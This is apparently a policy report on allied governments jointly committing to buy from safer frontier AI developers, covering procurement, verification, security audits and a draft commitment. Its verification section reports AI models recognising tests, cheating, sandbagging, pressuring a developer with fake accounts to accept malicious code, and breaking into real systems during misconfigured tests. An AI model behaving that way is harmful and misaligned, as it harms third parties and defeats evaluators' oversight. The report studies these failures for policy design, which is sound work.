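Anthropic argues that the government punished it for its views. The Pentagon could have met its own needs by buying from a competitor. Calling the company a danger went much further because it also scared off private customers. Tillipman points out that the federal government is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to federal business, and that no ordinary customer has all three roles.

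The courts have split over the designations. By June 2026, a court had temporarily blocked both the designation and the wider ban. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In a two-to-one decision on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

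Government purchasing power probably sways developers easily when a request is easy to meet, and much less easily when it involves something they have publicly promised not to do. Tillipman thinks every other frontier AI developer saw the consequences of Anthropic's defiance and drew its own conclusions. Developers did quickly promise to cooperate with the June order, which fits that view, but this is weak evidence because they had just gotten the order softened and several already let CAISI test their models. Anthropic kept its two limits and continued to grow.

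The case also complicates a joint commitment because some safety measures depend on the control that the appeals court's majority regarded as a risk. A developer has to keep some influence over a model it has already sold in order to watch for misuse, fix newly discovered flaws or withdraw the model if it behaves dangerously. If the allies' criteria rewarded this and the Pentagon's contracts forbade it, a developer might have to offer two versions of its service or choose between customers. Many developers would choose the Pentagon, since the United States is by far the larger customer in the estimates above.

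Economists model hold-up as a dispute over price, but here the two sides disagreed over terms of use. A company that had spent heavily to qualify for an AMC could lose its government sales over a similar disagreement, even if the contract guaranteed its price. The sponsors would therefore have to fix the terms of use in advance, along with the money.

### California and the European Union

In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new certifications for AI suppliers that would require them to explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order binds the agencies, so suppliers have no new duty until the certification becomes part of a tender or contract.

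Governments can collect a company's explanation of its safeguards more easily than evidence that they work, so California's certification could repeat the problems of Section 508 unless somebody checks companies' answers. The certification also overlaps only partly with what an AMC would cover. It concerns what a model produces for its users, while an AMC would also cover dangerous abilities and theft of the model.

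The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, regards procurement as the first line of defence for responsible AI in the public sector, but finds that agencies rarely take AI-specific considerations into account when they buy. They may not ask a supplier whether it has tested for bias, for example, so even a simple questionnaire would be an improvement.

The European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act is still a proposal and imposes no obligations until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. When the European Commission announced its plans for the Act in 2025, the main aim was to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission also wanted a common policy on how public bodies buy cloud services, which is the part that would affect suppliers.

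It is mostly concerned with capacity and Europe's dependence on foreign providers. Canada has similar aims and is buying Canadian-made AI tools for its public services through a new Office of Digital Transformation, according to Best Practice AI. These programmes and the British chip purchase suggest that allied governments currently use their AI budgets mainly to build up domestic industry. A joint commitment would send much of the money to American companies in return for safer models, which finance ministries may find harder to defend than 450 jobs at home.

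### Why public buyers struggle to set conditions

A government that wants to set safety conditions needs officials who can apply them. Anna Ida Hudig, Emma Marlene Kallina and Jatinder Singh interviewed buyers, suppliers and procurement experts in Britain and the EU about how this works in practice. The interviews were semi-structured, with prepared questions and room to follow up on the answers.

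The study's sample was small and included few people who place orders. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the study, lists 16 interviewees. Three worked in policy or digital roles in a national ministry or a city administration, and most of the others were consultants, researchers, lawyers or former officials. CHI 2026 map's *It's Just a Wild, Wild West*, a review of the study, quotes the researchers' caution that the findings "are not statistically generalisable", so the interviews can show what kinds of problem exist but not how common they are.

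The most important finding for an AMC is that much public-sector AI never goes through an AI tender. Public bodies usually get it as part of a general IT purchase or through a framework agreement, in which a government selects suppliers in advance and sets the terms for several years of orders. It also arrives in less visible ways. A supplier may use a routine update to add AI features to software an office already uses. AI may come inside another product, such as a vehicle or a traffic light. A pilot project can stay below the spending threshold for full purchasing rules and then continue indefinitely.

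An eligibility floor applies only when a government buys something, so it would miss most of these cases. Suppose a ministry bars developers that don't qualify, and its existing office software then switches to a model from one of them. The ministry hasn't broken its rule, because it hasn't bought anything new. To close the gap, governments would have to write the criteria into framework agreements and software contracts when these are renewed, and apply the criteria to updates as well as new orders. This could take years, but it would have a large effect, since a single framework agreement can supply many public bodies.

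The interviewees described four obstacles for officials who do run a proper tender:

- They lack clear guidance. Policies are inconsistent, and methods designed for ordinary IT do not suit systems that keep changing after the sale.
- They lack time and expertise. Purchasing teams are overworked, often know little about how their colleagues will use the system, and can't easily challenge a supplier's claims.
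- Large suppliers have a strong influence on what public bodies think they need, and steer them towards ready-made products. Complicated tenders and framework agreements put smaller companies at a disadvantage.
- Switching is expensive once a system is tied into the rest of an office's technology and data, and few buyers plan for it in advance.

A shared certificate would help most with officials' lack of expertise, because an official who can't judge a developer's security can still check whether it is on a list. It would also help with the lack of guidance if the sponsors supplied standard contract wording with the list. But it wouldn't lower the cost of switching developers, and a developer that knows its customers can't leave has little reason to fear losing its place on the list. Buyers would need to plan for an exit from the start, for instance by keeping control of their data and choosing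 systems that work with more than one model.

The certificate could also increase the influence of large suppliers. If assessment is expensive, only the biggest companies will pay for it, and they already have the advantage in tenders. The study's recommendations include joint purchasing, which would give small public bodies more bargaining power, and contracts flexible enough to let the buyer monitor a system after the award and respond to what it finds.

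American cities seem to have similar difficulties. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), based on interviews with 19 local-government employees, discusses gaps in staff knowledge of AI's harms, governments' lack of leverage over vendors, and confusion about who is responsible for overseeing a system. It cites earlier work in which federal buyers had no "clearly defined standards" for governing AI. A large central government can dictate terms to a developer, as the Pentagon tried to do, but a city council with a small order usually has to accept what it is offered. If the allies want their criteria to reach small buyers, they will have to negotiate on those buyers' behalf.

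## Whether testing, security and transparency criteria can be verified

A joint commitment would pay developers for being careful, so it needs an assessor who can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Let V be what the governments' business is worth to a developer that is certain to qualify, q the chance that a careful developer passes the assessment, and f the chance that a careless one passes anyway. A developer that cares only about profit will do the work if

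(q − f) · V > C

where C is the full cost of qualifying, as before. The earlier estimates left out f. In the middle case that includes the United States, the promise was worth $350 million with q at 80 percent, so V is about $440 million. If a careless developer has a 40 percent chance of passing, being careful gains it only $175 million. Poor assessment would then weaken the incentive as much as cutting the governments' spending in half.

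Nobody seems to have measured f for frontier AI developers. It is probably low for simple facts, such as whether a company ran a test or published a document, and much higher for predictions about whether a model will behave well in use.

### How an outside evaluation works

The nonprofit METR (2026), which tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The work went roughly as follows:

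1. METR and Anthropic agreed on a subject, which was how well the model could do AI research and development. A model that is very good at this could speed up the development of its own successors.
2. Anthropic handed over the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answered a questionnaire about what the model could do and what might keep it under control. METR also interviewed an employee who tracks this ability.
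3. METR compared this information with what it knew about earlier models and the rate of progress.
4. METR ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic gave it access for 10 business days and let it read the model's reasoning. One test asked the model to carry out an open-ended research project and write a report.
5. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR then signed off on the final text, and Anthropic published it in the model's system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and test results.

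METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and supplemented it with its own tests. Carbon registries also start from the seller's data, but their auditors can weigh the product themselves. An assessor with ten days and a few tasks can notice if a developer's account is inconsistent, but can't repeat most of the measurements behind it.

The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in n independent attempts is

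1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 10 percent chance of completing a harmful task on each attempt, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure, while one who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Better instructions, better tools and more computing time can raise the chance of success on each attempt. Two honest assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, unless the criteria state how many attempts to make and what help to give the model. Even then, a criminal trying to misuse the model will not be bound by that number of attempts.

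A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it used AI to check the model's written reasoning for signs of this. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the check helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not doing so, and found many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist meant to show that the results were not misleading. Both methods need the developer to cooperate, by sharing the reasoning and answering the checklist. Governments could make access to the reasoning a condition of qualifying and withdraw the certificate from a developer that gave false answers.

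### Dangerous abilities and safe behaviour

An assessor can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use the ability once, but proving that it lacks the ability takes tasks that are too hard for it, and assessors are running out of them. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the model's mistakes, the general trend and a little extra information from Anthropic.

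Safe behaviour is harder to certify because the worst failures may be rare. If a model behaves well in all n tests, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that it misbehaves in less than about 3/n of cases. After 1,000 such tests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 times a day for a model that carries out a million tasks a day.

That calculation assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which it may not do if it can tell them apart. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability by showing models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asking how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for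 people. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the tasks it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, an assessor who runs 1,000 of them will see about two failures and estimate a rate of 0.2 percent, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the assessor more confident in this estimate without making it more accurate.

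A test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows how models' ability to recognize tests could affect a certificate. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer in charge into accepting it. When AISI later replayed the scenario with other models, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. Anthropic would deserve credit under an AMC if the cause was better training, but if it was test recognition, governments would be paying for models that are good at spotting tests.

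The replays also suggest that assessors should not rely on a model's answers about how it would behave. Mythos 5 did not attack less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, yet when the institute asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the company's assessment of its behaviour.

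Tests can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the models were online.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four cases. The fourth was in a batch that the search had missed, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, without finding another case as serious. Four incidents are too few to estimate how often such searches miss one. But preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to a serious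 incident before the reviewers had read anything, and regular assessments could provide the same benefit even if the assessor's own tests are weak.

An AMC could therefore pay with some confidence for proper testing, including enough attempts, full access for the assessor and a thorough search of the records. It could also require stronger safeguards once a test has revealed a dangerous ability. A criterion that a model "behaves safely" would be much less reliable. Under the multitask argument, a large reward for passing it could also draw effort away from finding the failures the tests miss.

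### What the government testers can offer

The American and British institutes already have much of the access an assessor would need. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US institute examine major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* adds that the institute would work closely with its British counterpart on suggestions for making the models safer.

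The institute later became CAISI and signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The five agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. They are voluntary, and nothing in the announcements suggests that a model can pass or fail.

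Allied governments would struggle to use American test results because they can't see them. In June 2026, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). In November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The administration has also declined to give a nonprofit key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement in September that followed a lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

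The centre's independence is in doubt too. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Even if the testers were fair, a developer that had quarrelled with the White House, as Anthropic has, could reasonably worry about their verdict, and other governments would have no published evidence to check it against.

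NIST, the agency that houses the centre, has also started a new evaluation platform that is more useful for an AMC. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it will grade models on data that only NIST holds. This should make it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. Tillipman also recommended combining published rules with private questions for the government's tests of hacking ability.

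The British institute is more open. It published an account of the Mythos 5 incident even though the incident happened in its own test, which it ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Other governments could learn from that account, which they can't do with an unpublished American result. But the incident also shows that government testers need controls of their own, and sponsors would have to check the testers before relying on them to check developers.

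### What a security auditor can check

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies them has the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels based on the kinds of attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
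| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies when the theft is a top priority |

An auditor can check many of the protections that a security level requires, such as limits on how many people can copy the weights and how much data can leave the servers, records of every access, and staff vetting. The auditor can also hire people to try to break in. A successful break-in shows that the developer falls short, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it meets the level, because a state agency may have more time, better tools and a paid insider at the company.

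An audit could therefore give reasonable assurance at level 3 but very little at level 5. Some governments have an advantage over private auditors because they run agencies with the skills of a level 5 attacker. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to government break-in tests and staff vetting. Developers would have to trust the agency with their most valuable secrets, and an American company would probably trust the NSA more readily than it would a foreign service.

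Nobody can calculate how often security audits err, because a skilled thief may leave no trace. A company whose model weights have been stolen could keep passing audits for years. Products certified by Common Criteria laboratories resisted attack no better than other products, which is a reason not to assume that the error rate is low.

Mitch and colleagues' study of seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, identified four things that a regime needs:

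- an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it
- clear requirements
- a way to verify compliance
- a way to enforce it

When one of these was missing or weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps. An AMC has a simple means of enforcement, since governments can stop paying. Its weakest point would be the organisation, because the allies have no joint body that could inspect a data centre.

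The study's designs for AI also differ in what inspectors may do. Under a compulsory regime, government testers would try to break into developers' systems, inspectors would visit in person and the law would protect whistleblowers. The version based on federal purchasing would rely on incident reports, regular scans for known weaknesses and periodic third-party audits. Governments could also write visits and break-in tests into their purchasing contracts, but they would probably need legislation to protect whistleblowers fully.

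The purchasing version would also base its requirements on how sensitive the government's data is and how serious a failure would be. That makes sense for protecting the data, but not the model. A ministry that uses a model only to summarise public documents would ask for the lowest tier of security, but a thief who stole the weights from its supplier would get the same model as one who stole them from a military supplier. An AMC that aims to prevent theft should base the required level of security on what the model can do.

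Security has one practical advantage over testing. A developer's protections cover all the models it keeps in the same systems, so a security certificate need not expire with each release. An assessor could update it when the developer opens a new data centre or changes who has access.

### What disclosure laws already require

Transparency is the easiest criterion to check, but it is also the one on which governments could most easily waste money, because developers already have legal duties to disclose. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and finds four duties in all of them. Developers must write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts removed), assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce those risks. The nine include laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the code of practice that developers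 can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act.

The rules set different deadlines for reporting safety incidents. New York gives developers 72 hours, while in California and under the EU code the deadline depends on how serious the incident is. The state laws focus on catastrophes, such as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also includes large-scale manipulation and rights violations, and it covers smaller models. California and New York require developers to disclose whether they used an outside auditor, but not to hire one. Illinois requires outside evaluation, which legislators in California and New York considered requiring but dropped.

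An AMC that rewarded developers for publishing a safety framework would therefore pay them for something the law already requires. Rewarding outside audits would add little for developers covered by the Illinois law. Further legislation would leave fewer practices worth rewarding, and Michigan is considering a bill that would also require outside evaluation. Sponsors would have to drop criteria as they become legal requirements, or a smaller share of purchases would buy any extra safety.

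Developers still leave a lot undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the index added new questions and companies, so individual developers did not necessarily become more secretive.

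The index shows that independent researchers can score disclosure consistently and that a company can do far better than average. It is a poor measure of safety, though, because a developer can describe its training data in full and still protect its model badly. An AMC would need a shorter list of disclosures, limited to information that helps outsiders judge risk, such as the failures found in testing, how many attempts the testers made and how the developer uses its unreleased models.

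Checking that a document is true and adequate requires much more access than the simple task of checking that it exists. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), distinguishes between checking whether a developer follows its own published framework and checking whether that framework is good enough. ARI would let accredited private organisations do the first but never the second, which it regards as a public decision. Existing state laws require developers to publish a framework but don't guarantee that it is adequate. An AMC could fill this gap, but only if the governments can agree on what "adequate" means.

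Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that scientists can work towards standards. If she is right, governments could now pay developers to open their records to investigators, but could not yet reliably pay them for being low-risk.

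### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is a good test of what a third-party assessor can find out. In the report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting against their developers' or users' intentions) was low as of July. It based this on a series of claims, for instance that models probably can't do much covertly and that a serious hidden fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Each claim is a judgement about probability, so an assessor can't confirm it with a single measurement.

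In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have removed passages or blocked publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But METR attributed the level of risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities and much less to the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic included in the internal version but left out of the public one led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker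 than the public evidence suggested.

On this evidence, Anthropic would have qualified for an AMC if the criterion were that the risk is probably low, but not if the company had to show that its own methods could detect a high risk. The stricter criterion is better for an AMC, because a developer whose models are safe only because they are not yet very capable has done little to earn a premium. A certificate based on limited capability would also become invalid as soon as a much more capable model arrived.

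METR has shown that it will criticise a developer that gives it access. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In November 2026, METR reviewed the August version of the same argument in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

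Giving evaluators more access does not always mean that the public learns more. For a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, its internal review of that report, written answers and interviews with staff (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October 2026, giving six METR employees nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks, and that Anthropic has no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis.

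Yet Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help its competitors. That is a legitimate concern, and may even be a safety concern, but the removals mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on a question where, by METR's own account, much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations. Governments sponsoring an AMC could ask to read the full version in confidence, but rival developers, who also need to believe that the assessments are fair, could not.

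### Who chooses and pays the assessor

METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but it depended on Anthropic for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to give up the audit.

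METR's critical reviews are evidence that it does not simply approve what it is shown. The argument about authority is harder to answer, because an assessor that can lose its access after an unfavourable verdict has a reason to soften the next one, even if nobody mentions it. An AMC could remove much of that pressure by making access a condition of payment, so that a developer that shut out the assessor would also lose the certificate.

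The sponsors would still have to find enough assessors. ARI writes that no healthy market of private verifiers exists, and proposes three phases. In the first, government examiners would do all the checking, and some would work in permanent teams inside the companies, like those the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest American banks. In the second, each developer would also choose an accredited private verifier for each type of risk. In the third, which depends on the market maturing, two private verifiers would examine each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government, and government examiners would still do some of the work.

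Pairing a verifier chosen by the developer with an assigned one would help reveal lenient verifiers. If the chosen verifiers regularly passed companies that the assigned ones failed, the government would know which verifiers to investigate. However, using two verifiers would cost twice as much, and two that run the same tests would miss the same failures. Paying both the same fee whether the developer passes or fails, as in the model of private regulators described earlier, would remove another reason for leniency.

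An assessor that publishes its evidence also lets others check its work. Cotra argues that this would expose friendly or incompetent evaluators, because outside scientists could see how they reached their conclusions. For an AMC, publication would be a cheap supplement to paying a second verifier. But a developer may let the public see little of the evidence, as the redactions in METR's November assessment show.

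The timing of assessments also affects how many people are needed to do them. In a single exercise, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). In its June progress report, METR (2026) argues for regular assessments of a whole company over one-off tests at each release. Regular assessments would suit an AMC, which certifies developers rather than individual models. They would also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells, and a developer could release a new model without waiting for a new certificate. However, a much more dangerous model might come out just after an assessment, so the assessor would need the right to come back early.

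### Whether allies would accept each other's findings

As with the Common Criteria, allies would probably accept each other's results on a specified test more readily than a general finding that a developer's risk was low. Even METR's experts had little confidence when they concluded that Anthropic's risk was low.

Governments also differ in which risks they want assessed. A certificate based on American state laws could leave out manipulation and violations of rights, which the EU's rules cover. The sponsors could agree on a common core, such as hacking ability and protection against theft, and let each government add its own requirements. But every addition would bring back some of the duplicate work that a joint certificate is meant to avoid.

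Even a trusted foreign assessor needs access to the model. Another US export order like the one on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could cut off an assessor in London or Tokyo during an evaluation, through no fault of the developer, unless the order exempted testing. A commitment that relied on foreign assessors would therefore need a promise of access from the US government as well as from the developers.

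## Drafting a joint commitment

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for allied governments to make a joint, binding promise to buy from safer frontier AI developers, though several proposals contain parts of such a commitment.

### The published proposals

In 2026, several writers proposed pull funding for AI safety, mostly with philanthropists in mind. Delaney favours an AMC for devices that stop data centres from training models. He also thinks a prize could work for AI control, which includes using one model to monitor another. To win, a team would have to turn a weak model into a supervisor that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with a minimum reliability and within a fixed computing budget. These proposals would reward whoever builds a useful tool, but they would not make developers use it or change what governments buy.

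In a letter to President Trump in May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended that developers complete a pre-deployment evaluation and get approval for release before they can win federal contracts. This would set a minimum requirement for selling to one government, without promising any sales. The group warns that the next administration could easily reverse an executive order, and it asks for a statute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that governments require audits before they buy AI, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence.

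The Brookings proposal for middle powers is closest to an AMC in legal form. Participating governments would commit a set share of their purchases in certain categories for a set period and open their tenders to one another's suppliers. But the aim is to build up industries that depend less on the United States and China, so a supplier would not qualify by being more careful than its rivals.

RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* calls for Britain and Canada to share procurement, standards and testing, and to let allies in Europe and Asia join later. The proposal doesn't specify how much to spend and would not oblige either country to buy anything.

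*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closest in purpose to a joint AMC. It proposes that democracies use their collective purchasing power and access to their markets to demand verifiable safety. They would also impose border measures on uncertified AI services, which would affect private customers as well as governments. The plan therefore resembles trade regulation more than an AMC, and it includes no price, budget or promise to buy.

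A joint AMC could combine the binding share from Brookings with the American letter's evaluation requirement and RUSI's shared testing. It is less clear whether governments want one. Lawfare finds that the G7's statements on AI now emphasise safety less and prosperity more, so ministers might have to present the commitment mainly as a way to get reliable AI for public services.

### Members, money and what counts as a purchase

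The draft below uses invented terms to show what the governments would have to decide. In it, the first to sign are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, Japan and South Korea, all members of the international testing network. The United States may join later on the same terms.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht expects Washington to use trade and security cooperation to pressure an independent allied AI project, and thinks only a committed group of countries could hope to resist. A plan to buy mostly American models should provoke less opposition, but the members would still need an understanding with Washington. Chatham House recommends that countries aligning with a superpower seek bilateral agreements on what access they are guaranteed and when the superpower may suspend it.

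The members promise to spend at least $6 billion over four years, or $1.5 billion a year. This is slightly less than the $1.7 billion a year that these governments would pay frontier AI developers under the earlier middle estimate, so finance ministries would mostly be committing money they already expected to spend. Each member owes only its own share, and still owes it if another member leaves. Much of the EU's share would come from national budgets, so EU countries would have to sign as well.

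A developer generally can't sue over a promise that governments make to each other, so each member also signs a contract with every qualifying developer. If a member spends less than its share, it pays a quarter of the shortfall to the qualifying developers in proportion to their sales. A member that commits to spending $200 million a year and spends $160 million would pay them $10 million. Ministers will dislike paying for models nobody used, but without a penalty the promise would be little more than an estimate of what members expect to spend.

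Only the part of a purchase price that reaches a developer counts towards the minimum. If a consulting firm charges a ministry $35 million for a new system and pays $2 million for the model inside it, only the $2 million counts. Contractors and cloud companies must declare these payments. Free trials don't count towards the minimum, but the floor applies to them and to updates that replace the model in software an office already uses.

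### The floor and the higher tier

The floor applies to developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The draft takes these thresholds from the letter by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Affiliated companies count as one, so a developer can't avoid the floor by splitting itself up. Smaller developers may sell to the members without a certificate.

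A training-cost threshold of $100 million answers much of the objection that a floor would exclude small companies, but if training becomes cheaper, a company could build a dangerous model without reaching it. The members would have to lower the threshold over time or add one based on what a model can do.

A developer above either threshold qualifies if it does three things:

- It gives a third-party assessor full access before release, for tests with a stated number of attempts.
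- It protects each model it offers the members at a security level that matches the model's abilities.
- It discloses the failures that testing found.

The assessor does not certify that a model is safe, because current tests cannot support such a finding.

Anyone may download an open-weight model, so its developer can't protect it from theft. The draft instead lets the developer qualify if the assessor tests the model with its safeguards removed, as a malicious user would, and finds none of the listed dangerous abilities. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that open weights let many more researchers look for flaws, but accepts that they may also make the worst misuse more likely. The draft would admit weaker open models but exclude the most capable ones, because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

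A higher tier rewards developers that go further. They accept regular assessments of the whole company, including models they use only internally, and protect their most capable models against the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies. In return, they receive

top-up = 0.10 × sales to members × a

where a is the share of the developer's computing power that goes to models the assessor covers. A developer that sells the members $500 million a year and has 60 percent of its computing power covered gets $30 million. It gets $50 million if the assessor covers everything. The members pay this under a separate contract, because British award criteria must relate to what the government is buying.

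If three developers split the $1.5 billion equally, each sells the members $500 million a year. Under the earlier assumptions about margins and risk, those sales are worth about $440 million to a developer that would otherwise lose them all. The full top-up adds about $100 million, which is the only incentive for a developer that doubts the members will enforce the floor.

### Who certifies developers

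A joint body accredits the assessors, assigns them to developers and pays them the same fee whether a developer passes or fails. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar nonprofit, modeled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit would set standards for AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It might check an audit by having another auditor repeat it with the same access. Several governments would have the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control it.

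The members' public testing institutes carry out the first assessments, since there are too few private assessors. Private firms can take over some of the work later, under rules on conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they assess. It notes that in other professions, concerns about an auditor's independence arise once a single client supplies 10 or 15 percent of its fees. There are so few frontier AI developers that a specialist firm would easily exceed that share, which is another reason for the joint body to pay for the assessments.

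The members are also the developers' customers, so a member may be in a contract dispute with a developer while assessing it. In its letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that government reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. The draft adopts this rule and transfers the assessment to another member's institute in such cases.

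Decisions need four of the six members' votes. Brookings also recommends a supermajority, so that no member can dominate or hold out. Weighting votes by financial contribution would defeat this purpose. The EU has about 59 percent of the six members' combined population, so if contributions were proportional to population and decisions needed two-thirds of the weighted vote, it could block any decision alone.

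Large developers will try to influence the criteria. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues for accepting the idea if governments and civil society take part and the standards are binding. Its example is the Basel rules on bank capital, which countries agree on jointly and national regulators enforce. Under the draft commitment, members would likewise agree on the criteria jointly, and each member's purchasing offices would enforce them.

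The joint body needs the developers' technical knowledge, but an established company could recommend tests that it already runs and that newcomers would find expensive. Under the draft, developers may comment publicly but not vote, and the joint body pays for a newcomer's first assessment. Large developers would still know more than anyone else about which tests are practical, so they would keep some influence.

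### Losing the certificate, emergencies and members that buy elsewhere

A certificate lists the facts it depends on, such as the model's version and safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "live certification" for a system in which an important change puts the certificate in doubt until someone reviews it. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count, so the draft names a few that do, including a more capable model, a new data centre that holds the weights, and a serious incident.

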